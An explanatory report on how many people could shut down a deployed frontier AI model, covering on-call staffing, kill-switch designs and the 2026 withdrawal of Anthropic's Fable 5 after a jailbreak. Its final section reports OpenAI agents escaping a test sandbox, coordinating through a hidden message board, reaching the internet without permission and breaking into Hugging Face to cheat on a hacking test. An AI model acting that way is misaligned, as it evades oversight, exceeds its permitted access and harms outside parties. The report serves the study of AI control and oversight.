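# How many people can actually shut down a deployed frontier AI system

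## What shutting down a model involves, and which people are being counted

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies that build them include Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. A model counts as deployed once it is running and in use, whether by the public, a few selected customers or only the staff of the company that built it. Shutting a model down means ending all use of it. This goes further than cutting off one customer or doing a rollback, in which engineers replace a faulty version of a model or program with the previous one.

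American politicians and researchers were already discussing how to recall or shut down dangerous models in 2023, and in 2026 members of Congress introduced bills that would require "kill switches" for them. Most of the discussion has been about whether a switch would work and who should have the right to order its use. Much less has been about how many people could operate one, and no AI company appears to have published a figure. The public evidence is indirect. It includes cases where companies withdrew or halted models, postmortems of outages (written accounts of an incident, its causes and the repairs), cases of insiders misusing their access, bills before legislatures, and the safety frameworks in which AI companies set out their policies on severe risks, including when they will restrict or halt a model. Any estimate based on this evidence depends on what a person must do to stop a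 model and which people are counted.

### How a deployed model runs

A model is a file of learned numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it. To serve customers, engineers copy the weights onto many machines, often in several data centres. Each machine or group of machines that holds a full copy can answer requests without the others. Software receives each request, checks the customer's account, identifies the requested model and passes the request to a copy with spare capacity. The copy computes an answer, a step called inference, and the software sends it back. Engineers start, stop and configure all these machines through another set of systems, called the control plane.

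The machines can be of different kinds and belong to different companies. Anthropic's models run on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's TPUs, according to its postmortem on a series of faults in August and September 2025, which InfoQ (2025) reported. In the worst hour, a routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A wrong setting on the TPU servers corrupted some answers from three models, for four days in two of them and about nine in the third. The copies were separate enough that, of two customers who asked for the same model, one could reach a working copy and the other a faulty one, depending on where the software sent their requests.

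Converge Digest's *What We Know About Anthropic's Infrastructure Commitments So Far* (2026) lists smaller cloud providers in addition to those chips, and Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* names Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX among Anthropic's computing suppliers. EconoTimes' *AWS and Anthropic Offer On-Site Claude to Enterprise Customers* reports that on 1 December 2026 Anthropic and Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, announced that business customers would be able to use Claude in their own buildings, on machines that AWS operates.

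This is why Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) observes that there is no single plug to pull. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, a Scientific American article of September 2026, that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable, but he thought that doing the same on a global scale would be almost impossible. A deployed model runs on a great many machines, and although any one of them is easy to stop, stopping the model means knowing where all of them are and having some way to reach every one.

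### Degrees of stopping

A company with a misbehaving model can choose among several steps, some of them very mild.

| Step | What ends | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Block a user | Use by one account or group | Everyone else's use |
| Restrict a feature | One ability, such as browsing the web or running long tasks | All other use |
| Disable the model's name in the interface | New requests from customers who ask for that model | The copies stay loaded, and staff may still be able to use them |
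| Roll back | Use of the newest version | Use of the version before it |
| Stop all computation | Every running copy, inside the company and outside it | Nothing, until someone with the weights starts the model again |
| Lock away the weights | The company's ability to restart the model | Any copies that other people hold |

Only stopping all computation fully meets the definition of shutdown, and locking away the weights makes the shutdown last. Most customers would experience disabling the model's name as a shutdown. Disabling the name probably also requires the fewest people, since one change in the routing software can cut off access to every copy behind that name. The number of people who can remove a model from a menu may therefore be quite different from the number who can stop it from running.

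Much of this ladder comes from *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The report sorts a developer's options into restrictions on users, limits on how often anyone can call the model, limits on its capabilities, limits on its permitted uses, and shutdown. Under shutdown, it lists four acts: pulling the model from the market, disconnecting power to the part of the data centre that hosts it, destroying the model and its associated systems, and barring any redeployment until an independent review approves it.

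One of their invented scenarios shows why a company might skip the milder steps. Users of a leaked rival model find ways to defeat the filters on "Model C", which starts giving out instructions for making dangerous pathogens. The company considers keeping the service open for a short list of trusted customers, but removes the model for everybody because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts and carry on. Before the decision, the company's security operations centre (the team that watches for threats around the clock) takes the matter to the chief information security officer and calls an emergency meeting. The scenario does not give the number of people at the meeting.

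Shutdown is also disruptive. O'Brien and colleagues point out that it can break the products customers have built on a model, push those customers to a competitor and, in some industries, lead to deaths. The early withdrawals they cite were less disruptive because they happened before much depended on the systems. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled its model Galactica after three days. Vermeer made a similar point to Hall in 2026, saying that the incentives run against using a kill switch even where building one is easy. Companies would probably reserve such a consequential decision for senior people, who may not be the people able to carry it out.

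The 2023 report treats the developer as the one who acts. It covers only models whose developer, or another party upstream of the users, controls access, so it excludes models whose weights anyone can download. It notes that partner companies holding the weights and firms supplying the computing may also have a say in a shutdown. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 explainer by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), focuses on those other parties. It describes many levels at which someone can interrupt an AI system, from the chips and buildings to the software and network connections through which the system acts on the world. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the people or organisations with technical control at that level, who may not be the developer.

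Every level also offers narrow and broad actions. An owner can block a single network address or cut the links between many, and can disconnect one chip in a data centre or the whole site. Broader actions do more collateral damage, so Feldgoise and colleagues want the choice to depend on the incident. Blocking an address or an account may be enough to stop a criminal who is misusing a commercial model. An AI agent (a model that acts by itself over many steps) that has escaped a test environment without its operator noticing may require several broad actions at once and more coordination among the owners. They say that before anyone issues an order, somebody has to work out where the incident is coming from, which mechanism would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that mechanism and how to contact them, and how to verify that it worked.

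People outside the lab can control some shutdown switches. MuleSoft, a software company that is part of Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch". Axios reports that an operator can use it to halt a single request, session or agent, or a company's whole account, by blocking the credentials that the agent needs. A customer's own technician could use it without contacting the model's developer, and the model would keep running for everyone else.

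Cutting the electricity may be among the least useful ways to shut down a model, though it is the one most people think of first. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), calls cutting power from the grid "at best a weak backstop", partly because on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events after they lost their grid connection. A grid operator can therefore cut the supply but does not control whether the model runs. Draft law also covers several levels of shutdown. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require developers to be able to suspend single accounts, cut off user access and stop inference altogether.

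### Four conditions

A person counts as able to shut down a model only if four things are true of them at the same time.

The person needs authority, meaning that the company's rules or the law allow them to order the stop without asking anyone more senior. O'Brien and colleagues say that a developer's response plan should spell out who has this authority, so that shutdowns happen when, and only when, the company needs them. They decline to recommend how to divide it. The broadest model they describe is the Andon cord, which Toyota introduced so that any worker on the production line could trigger a pause. Amazon has borrowed the idea, and its customer support agents can pull a product from sale after reports of defects. An AI company that copied this would give hundreds of people authority. A company that reserves the decision to its chief executive gives it to one, and then needs a chain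 of command for when that person can't be reached. Other arrangements fall in between. Axios reports that when OpenAI's monitoring raises an alarm about a dangerous agent, the staff who respond must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. With such a rule, the company makes much of the decision in advance and leaves the rest to whoever is on duty.

Access is the practical ability to carry out the order, through accounts and permissions on the control plane or by entering the building where the machines are. Companies limit these permissions because anyone who holds them could also stop a model for a bad reason. Many also keep break-glass access, which bypasses the normal approvals in an emergency and which the company logs and reviews afterwards. This lets a company keep everyday permissions few and still be able to stop a model at any hour.

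The authority to shut down a model is easy to confuse with the access needed to do it, and public debate tends to deal with authority. Colgan and colleagues complain that current policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it.

Somebody also has to know which systems to stop, in what order, and how to check that nothing is still running. Some of this can go into a runbook, the written steps for handling a given emergency, but a runbook that nobody has tried may not work. Google's *Being On-Call*, a chapter of the company's handbook for the engineers who keep its services running, warns that people who spend long periods away from live systems become overconfident or underconfident, and that the gaps in their knowledge show up only during an incident. Google's remedies are regular duty, role-played emergencies and an annual company-wide disaster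 drill. A full shutdown of a flagship model is much rarer than an ordinary outage, so regular duty would teach engineers little about it, and they would have to rely on drills.

The last condition is that the person can be reached in time. How soon that is depends on the emergency, and Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley told Hall that those who decide may have to do so before the facts are known. People outside the company face a further delay. ControlAI, a campaign group, warns in *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, its case for legislation, that a developer who spots a serious problem in another company's system could need hours or days to find the right people there and persuade them. The group gives no measurement of this delay, but its estimate is believable.

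### How the numbers shrink

Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, and each condition for being able to shut down its model excludes most of them. The emergency policy lets 30 people order a full stop: six executives and 24 engineers who take turns leading incident response. Two hundred engineers hold permissions that would let them stop the model everywhere it runs. Fifty people have rehearsed the whole procedure. At 4 a.m. on a Sunday, 100 people would answer a call within ten minutes.

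Each of these groups has at least 30 members. But the six executives have no permissions on the control plane, which leaves 24 people with both authority and access. Fifteen of them have rehearsed the procedure. Two of those 15 are on duty that night and one more is awake, so three people out of 2,000 can stop the model in the next ten minutes.

Three is a good result compared with chance. If authority, access, knowledge and wakefulness were distributed among employees at random, the expected number of people with all four would be 2,000 × 0.015 × 0.1 × 0.025 × 0.05, or about 0.004, which is effectively nobody. The overlap exists only because the company gave the same engineers authority, permissions and training, then put them on a rota. A large staff with broad permissions is therefore poor evidence that anyone could act quickly, and evidence that the company has planned for a shutdown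 is better.

People can also meet the conditions together. An executive who has only the authority can call an engineer who has the permissions and knows the procedure, but then both must be reachable and agree to the shutdown.

For this reason, "how many people can shut it down" has at least three answers, which can differ widely. The in-principle count is the number of people with authority, access and knowledge, regardless of when or how quickly they could act. In the invented company, it is 15. The reachable count is the number of those people who could act within minutes at a given hour, here three. The consent count is the smallest number of people who must agree for the stop to happen. Here it is one, because any of the 24 incident leaders may act alone. It would be two under two-person approval, which requires a second authorised person to consent to a sensitive action.

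A high reachable count is clearly good for safety, but the best consent count is harder to determine. A consent count of one allows a fast stop but raises insider risk, the chance that someone with legitimate access misuses it or acts because an outsider has tricked or coerced them. Some proposed designs would make chips stop by default. Nitzberg suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip could stop working unless it received a "keep-alive" message every minute. Axios describes a related 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for chips that run only with a valid operating licence. With such hardware, a stop requires no action at the machines, and the people to count are those who can withhold the message.

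### What an on-call rota implies

At most hours of the week, the reachable count depends on who is on call. An on-call engineer is the person whose turn it is to answer alarms within minutes, day or night. Google's *On-Call*, a chapter in a later companion volume, explains that most of the company's teams still need someone to handle urgent problems because they have not fully automated their operational work.

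*Being On-Call* says Google wants its reliability engineers to spend at least half their time on engineering projects and no more than a quarter on call. It assumes two people, a primary and a secondary, are on call at any time. Filling both posts around the clock therefore takes at least 2 ÷ 0.25 = 8 engineers, which is Google's minimum for a team at a single site. With week-long shifts, each of the eight is on call one week in four. A team split between two sites needs at least six engineers at each, or twelve in all. If the sites are in different time zones, they can hand over to each other so that nobody works nights.

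Two people are on call at any one hour, whether the team has eight members or twelve. Sometimes only one of them belongs to the team, because related teams may act as secondary for each other and pick up alarms that the primary engineer misses. The developers of a service usually keep their own round-the-clock rota, and the on-call engineer can ask them for help, so three is perhaps a fairer figure for a serious incident.

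The handbook also implies a maximum team size. Google sizes its teams so that every engineer is on call at least once or twice a quarter, to keep skills fresh. With two on-call posts a week, a 13-week quarter has 26 turns, so a single-site team can have at most 26 engineers if each takes one turn, or 13 if each takes two. A service run on Google's principles would therefore have between eight and 26 people with the access and the general knowledge, of whom two can act within minutes. The typical response time is five minutes for services that face the public and 30 for less urgent ones. The five-minute target is stricter because a service that promises to work 99.99% of the time can be down for only about 13 minutes a quarter, which is less time than an engineer would use by taking 15 minutes to reach a laptop.

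These numbers are a proxy, because no frontier lab's on-call rota is publicly known, and there are reasons to think the labs' figures differ. Google wrote its rule in the mid-2010s for services such as Search and Gmail, and for a company with plenty of engineers. More importantly, the rule covers people who keep a service running. They will nearly always have the access to take it down, but the rule doesn't give them authority to withdraw a product that earns billions of dollars, and under the handbook they are expected to escalate serious problems. The figure of two is best read as an estimate of how many people with the access to shut a service down are available at a given hour.

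Rotas of this size are also fragile. A team's "bus factor" is the number of people who would have to be hit by a bus before the work stopped, and a low one indicates key-person dependency. If one engineer leaves a team of eight, the other seven must each be on call 29% of the time. If two leave, the figure is 33%, well over Google's limit. *Manageable on call for companies without money printers*, a practitioner's blog post, describes how a rota that felt sustainable for months can become unbearable after one or two departures, leading more people to look for other jobs. That is one engineer's experience, but the arithmetic supports it. For a full model shutdown, the bus factor could be lower still, because a rota can be fully staffed with people who have never rehearsed one.

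A model that runs on several companies' clouds may also need more than one on-call rota. Suppose one team manages the routing software, three others each manage the machines on a different cloud, and every team has two people on call. At any hour, eight people can then stop some part of the model. Either person on call for routing could remove it from the menu of available models. To stop all computation, at least one person from each of the three cloud teams has to respond and act, so the consent count is three even if no rule requires a second signature. Running a model on more clouds increases both the number of people who can stop part of it and the number who must act to stop all of it.

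## Anthropic switches off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

On the evening of Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its two most powerful models from all customers worldwide, less than five hours after receiving an order from the U.S. Commerce Department. Both models came back at the start of July. Journalists have reconstructed the decision almost hour by hour and named many of the people involved, but much less is public about who carried it out.

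### The release and Amazon's warning

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic deployed Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests for what looks like help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of selected customers, which use it to find and repair software flaws.

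Within days, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon sells Claude through its cloud and has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and that the government heard about the finding almost by accident. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

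The delay that ControlAI feared in reporting a problem with another company's model did not occur here. But Amazon was Anthropic's investor, supplier and customer, and its chief executive was already talking to the White House. A university group with the same finding would probably have faced a longer delay.

The two sides never agreed on how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic later found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit. A U.S. official told Axios that the government had run its own tests. The government may have had a second motive. A person familiar with the matter said that officials suspected a China-linked group of having accessed Mythos (Albergotti, 2026, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). An Anthropic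 spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised this with the company.

A few weeks earlier, the government had asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecommunications company's access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had complied quickly. Blocking one customer is the mildest kind of stop, whereas on 12 June the government wanted both models switched off.

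### Friday afternoon: asked or ordered

An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. But an administration official told Axios that officials had talked to Anthropic for hours early on Friday and failed to persuade it to pull the model.

Politico published a detailed account of the calls, and *The Once And Future Fable #2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes much of it. Two officials told Politico that when the administration tried to reach Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, it heard that he was unavailable because he was at a wellness retreat. A company spokesperson called this "absolutely false". A person close to Anthropic said that officials first asked for Amodei at around noon and that he was on the phone with them within an hour and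 15 minutes. This person said Anthropic offered other senior leaders in the meantime.

The evidence about the retreat favours Anthropic. The officials were anonymous, while the company denied the story on the record and Ashlee Vance, a journalist who was reporting from its headquarters that Friday, rejected it under his own name. But Anthropic's side also describes a delay. An hour and a quarter is a quick response from the head of a large company to an unannounced request, but it is most of a 90-minute deadline. If Amodei came on the line at about 1:15 p.m., the 90 minutes were already running, and he had about 75 minutes left to learn what the problem was, decide what to do and have engineers do it.

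None of the accounts makes clear whether the other leaders had the authority to withdraw the models. If they did, officials could have had a decision from one of them at noon, and Amodei's absence made no difference. Otherwise, Anthropic relied on a single person for its most urgent decisions.

Once they reached him, Amodei joined three calls with roughly half a dozen senior officials, including Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow and asked for more time and information. He did not commit to pulling the model, and at one point Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

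Accounts also differ on whether the company was free to say no. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Amodei refused. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after "begging them for hours". A person close to Anthropic answered that nobody had begged or even asked, and that there had been only a deadline. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking said that the company's first position was "no", while a source close to Anthropic said that the company had not refused to resolve the issue.

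Despite their differences, both sides accept that the government wanted the models offline that afternoon and that Anthropic left them running. A company can refuse a deadline that has no legal order behind it, and Anthropic in effect did so by letting 2:30 p.m. pass. During those hours it had the authority and the access to stop its own models, and it chose not to. Anthropic does not invoke its own safety framework in any of the accounts.

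thezvi considers the demand baseless but argues that Anthropic should have complied once officials would not withdraw it, to set a precedent that when the government raises a security concern, a developer takes the model down first and sorts out the facts afterwards. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, no frontier developer could release anything, since every safeguard in the industry has such gaps. Both arguments have force. An emergency stop that requires the developer to agree that there is an emergency will be slow whenever the developer disagrees, however many engineers are available to carry it out.

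### Why an order about foreign nationals reached everyone

Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Lutnick, at President Trump's direction, called Amodei to say that the issue needed to be resolved quickly and that a letter was on its way. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received the letter at 5:21 p.m. The 90-minute deadline had expired two hours and 51 minutes earlier.

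In the letter, Lutnick placed both models under export controls, the rules that govern what American companies may send abroad. Anthropic now needed government approval to offer either model to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign national anywhere, and it risked criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Under the letter, the company could still serve Americans.

In practice, Anthropic could not cut off only foreign nationals, because the order also covered those inside the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule in American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil can count as shipping it to that person's home country. Blocking connections from abroad would therefore not have been enough. A company can usually tell roughly where a request comes from, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Because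 the order took effect at once, Anthropic suspended both models for everybody.

According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the definition of foreign persons that Commerce relied on excludes lawful residents of the United States. Anthropic would therefore have needed to know each user's immigration status as well as their nationality. The essay also questions whether using a model remotely is an export at all.

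The shutdown of Mythos 5 is harder to explain, because the model's customers were a short list of known organisations. The likely explanation is that those organisations also employ foreign nationals, and Anthropic could not see which employee was using the model. Lutnick's later letter supports this. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that when Commerce let some organisations have Mythos 5 back on 26 June, Lutnick explicitly extended the permission to their foreign national employees.

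The officials seem to have understood all this. Amodei called Lutnick back on Friday night after realising that the letter meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

The order also covered Anthropic's own staff. Many of the company's foreign-born employees need its models for their work. DW, citing the New York Times, noted that the order could stop employees in allied countries such as Canada and the United Kingdom from using the models. The Harvard Law Review essay treats employees who work directly with the weights as the clearest case of a deemed export. The people who load, move and restart a model could well be in that group. An order like this one can therefore bar some of a model's operators from handling it when the company most needs them.

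This probably mattered little for the withdrawal itself, because an engineer can take a model off a menu without accessing the weights. It would have mattered more for the repairs that followed, since anyone working on Fable 5's safeguards would need to run the model to test them. Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign staff for Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the controls on Fable 5 lasted four days longer. No source gives the number of employees affected or describes how Anthropic reassigned their work.

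### The evening of 12 June

Several monitoring services keep timestamped copies of the notices that companies post on public status pages about faults and interruptions. IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of Anthropic's notice as 12:50 a.m. Universal Time on 13 June, which is 8:50 p.m. Eastern on 12 June. Pulsetic's page of the same title (2026) gives the same time. The notice covered the Claude website and the interface through which other companies' programs reach the models. Amazon's notice, copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), followed at 9:26 p.m. In it, Amazon explained that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models for all users in all regions.

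| Eastern time, 12 June | Event | Distance from the letter |
|---|---|---|
| About noon | Officials first ask for Amodei (Anthropic's side's account) | 5 h 21 min before |
| About 1:00 p.m. | Government call with a 90-minute deadline (Anthropic's side's account) | 4 h 21 min before |
| About 1:15 p.m. | Latest time by which Amodei is on the phone (Anthropic's side's account) | 4 h 6 min before |
| About 2:30 p.m. | Deadline passes | 2 h 51 min before |
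| 5:21 p.m. | Letter arrives | 0 |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic's status notice | 3 h 29 min after |
| 9:26 p.m. | Amazon's status notice | 4 h 5 min after |
| About 10:00 p.m. | Users have lost access | About 4 h 40 min after |

Axios, like Herrera and Nolan, reports that the withdrawal was complete by 10 p.m., and the two notices are consistent with that. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. So a company can withdraw a frontier model from the public worldwide in a single evening.

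The shutdown took about nine hours, counting from the government's call at 1 p.m. The two sides argued for the first 48% of that time, before there was any order. Another 39% passed between the letter and Anthropic's notice, and the final 13% between the notice and the time by which users had lost access.

Engineering may have taken very little of this time. After 5:21 p.m. Anthropic also had to work out what the letter required, Amodei telephoned Lutnick, and somebody wrote a public statement several hundred words long. None of the accounts times the technical change separately, so it might have taken five minutes or most of the three and a half hours. The recorded times give only upper limits of about three and a half hours for Anthropic's own notice and a little over four and a half for everything, including Amazon. Both are longer than the government's 90-minute deadline, so the case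 does not prove that Anthropic could have met it even if Amodei had agreed at once.

The time of day also helped. Anthropic is based in San Francisco, three hours behind Washington, so the government's call came at 10 a.m. on a working day, the letter at 2:21 p.m. and the status notice at 5:50 p.m. Staff therefore knew for more than four hours before the letter arrived that they might have to switch the models off. NDTV, summarising the New York Times, reports that the 90-minute message set off a rush inside the company to prepare customers for disruption. Probably almost as many qualified people were within reach as at any time in the week, so that evening is a poor guide to what would happen at 4 a.m. on a Sunday with no notice.

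### What kind of stop it was

Anthropic announced that it was disabling the models for customers, but did not say it had stopped every running copy. The order did not require a full shutdown, since American employees could lawfully keep using both models, and Anthropic almost certainly did not carry one out.

There is good evidence that copies kept running. During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 and measured how often it blocked Amazon's technique. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic and CAISI probably needed a working copy of the model to do this properly. On the ladder of possible stops, the 12 June suspension belongs with disabling the model's name in the interface.

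Conditions were also about as easy as they could be. No account suggests that the model resisted, and no intruder was inside Anthropic's systems. The company's other models and its communication systems kept working, so staff could coordinate as usual while customers switched to an older model such as Claude Opus 4.8.

The shutdown may have had a small side effect. IsDown (2026) lists elevated errors on Opus 4.8 from 10:03 p.m. Eastern that night, a few minutes after users lost Fable 5. Customers suddenly switching to the older model could explain the errors, but the timing could equally be a coincidence, because the same log lists errors on one Claude model or another on most days that week.

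### The cloud companies and the customers downstream

Amazon's notice is the most useful evidence of who had to act. Amazon sells access to Claude to its own account holders through its Bedrock service. Anthropic "asked" Amazon to revoke that access, so at least part of the worldwide withdrawal depended on another company's staff. Amazon posted its notice 36 minutes after Anthropic's, but the time of the request is not public, so we can't tell how long Amazon took to respond.

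Amazon had good reason to cooperate because it had raised the alarm. By then, the developer and the government also wanted the same thing. A cloud company that received conflicting instructions, or stood to lose a lot of revenue, might take longer.

When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it listed Amazon's cloud, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as places where it still had to re-enable the model. The withdrawal therefore reached at least three outside platforms, but the accounts of that evening do not cover how Google and Microsoft cut access or how many people it took.

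For companies that had built Claude into their own products, the stop took effect whether or not they did anything. Notion, which makes note-taking software, announced that it had disabled Fable 5 at 3:04 a.m. on 13 June, according to Pulsetic's *In compliance with Anthropic and US policy, we have disabled Fable 5* (2026). If Pulsetic recorded that time in Universal Time, as it did for Anthropic's notice, it was 11:04 p.m. Eastern on 12 June, a little over two hours after Anthropic's announcement. Netlify, a web hosting company, reported at 4:25 a.m. Eastern that requests to Fable 5 through its service were failing, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026).

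### How many people carried it out

No published account gives the names or number of the engineers who withdrew the models at Anthropic or at any of the cloud companies. On the political side, reporters have identified the president, the Treasury and Commerce secretaries and the national cyber director, and have put the number of senior officials on the calls at about six.

Some of the missing detail can be inferred. Somebody at Anthropic had to decide to comply, and the evidence points to Amodei, who dealt with Lutnick personally before and after the letter. Whether he needed the consent of the board or other executives is not public. Somebody then had to change Anthropic's own services, and somebody at Amazon had to change Bedrock. If Amodei did not work the controls himself, at least three people in two companies were involved. The true number was surely higher, because Anthropic also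 had to interpret a legal order, tell its customers and reach two other clouds, but the evidence does not support a higher minimum.

According to NDTV's summary, management's explanation to staff changed several times. Some employees first heard that the issue was foreign companies' access to the models, and others later heard that there was a serious security flaw. "Does anyone know what to believe?" one employee wrote. Several doubted the government's motives. Yet there is no report of anyone refusing to carry out the withdrawal or trying to delay it. The letter mentioned criminal penalties and the chief executive backed the decision, so the people who carried it out apparently did not need to be persuaded that it was right.

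### Bringing the models back

Restoring the models took far longer than withdrawing them. By Sunday 14 June, senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington. Officials told Axios that the Commerce Department would meet three of them on Monday: Logan Graham, who evaluates models for risks, Dave Orr, the head of safeguards, and Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. Amodei let others take the lead after the first calls, according to *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government* (Kahn, 2026), and the company put co-founder Tom Brown and policy chief Sarah Heck in charge of the negotiations. A source told Axios that Amodei never stepped aside, and that Brown's technical knowledge let him go through the model's behaviour line by line with government specialists.

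A U.S. official told Axios that Anthropic arrived wanting to show it had already resolved the problem, but CAISI and the National Security Agency judged its changes insufficient, and the company made more. The agency heads then approved the result one after another, according to the official. Restarting the models therefore took the agreement of several agencies, although one letter from a cabinet secretary, acting for the president, had been enough to stop them.

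On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the company was working to restore their access as quickly as possible. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and on 1 July Fable 5 was available again worldwide through Anthropic's own services, with the cloud platforms to follow. Notion's interruption lasted 18 days and 19 hours.

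The eventual remedy was much milder than the withdrawal, in effect restricting one ability and leaving the rest of the model alone. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8, but it also raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. It might have satisfied both sides if it had existed on 12 June, but it took more than two weeks of training, testing and negotiation. Switching off the whole model was the only step anyone could complete within hours that afternoon.

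Anthropic also announced a new team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, the company promised to begin deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed the severity. That should shorten the time between an outsider's discovery and Anthropic's response. The company did not say how large the team was or whether its members could suspend a model on their own authority.

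## OpenAI halts an internal model after the Hugging Face breach, July 2026

The model that OpenAI shut down in July 2026 was used only internally, and OpenAI had no plans to release it. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, says that a small number of staff used it for research. It was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, and OpenAI had trained it to persist at long tasks and collaborate with other agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post published the same day, calls it Internal Model 1.

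During ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, agents running on Internal Model 1, and a few running on GPT-5.6 Sol, escaped the closed environment they were meant to work in. Between 11 and 13 July, looking for ways to cheat on the test, they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

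No customer depended on Internal Model 1, so stopping it would have delayed some of OpenAI's research but not reduced its sales. After on-call staff first looked into the test, it still ran for three more weeks, with one short break. OpenAI then needed ten days to find and stop every copy of the model.

### The warnings before 19 July

In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents that should have been isolated from each other left notes. The team also saw agents accessing the internet without permission. Training continued, and OpenAI has not named the team or said whom it told.

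On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about network scanning inside the research systems. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the message board and reaching into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

This is a rare public record of on-call staff considering whether to stop a frontier model's work. They were reachable on a Saturday and had found the right run. Stopping it was evidently an option, although the word "advised" leaves open whether they could have ordered it. Authority, access, knowledge of the procedure and being reachable don't help if the person who has them doesn't think there is an emergency.

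OpenAI does not explain their reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, is right to complain that the technical report contains essentially no reasoning by any OpenAI employee. One likely explanation is that ExploitGym asks models to hack software, so an alarm about hacking could easily have looked like the test working as intended.

A week later, the agents used the internal software library they were supposed to install packages from so heavily that it went offline. Responders opened a security incident on Sunday 5 July and found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the library. They took it down, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the library and blocked the route the agents had used. According to METR, OpenAI paused some evaluations in the meantime.

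By then, both the team that had watched the agents in May and the people who responded on 27 June knew about the message board. The leaders in charge of the 5 July response did not realize it existed or understand why it mattered. OpenAI admits this but doesn't explain why the information hadn't reached them in the eight days since the on-call investigation.

Part of the answer may be how OpenAI classified such events. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the later breach mainly as a security issue, and only afterwards as misalignment, meaning that the models were pursuing their goals by means their developer did not want. Security staff who treat an incident as a break-in will close the security hole and restore the service, which is what OpenAI did between 5 and 7 July. The repair did not change the models'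 behaviour, and the models soon found another hole.

On 7 July OpenAI approved a restart, and its researchers launched tens of thousands of agents. The earliest runs that METR examined began at about 21:00 Universal Time that day. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July.

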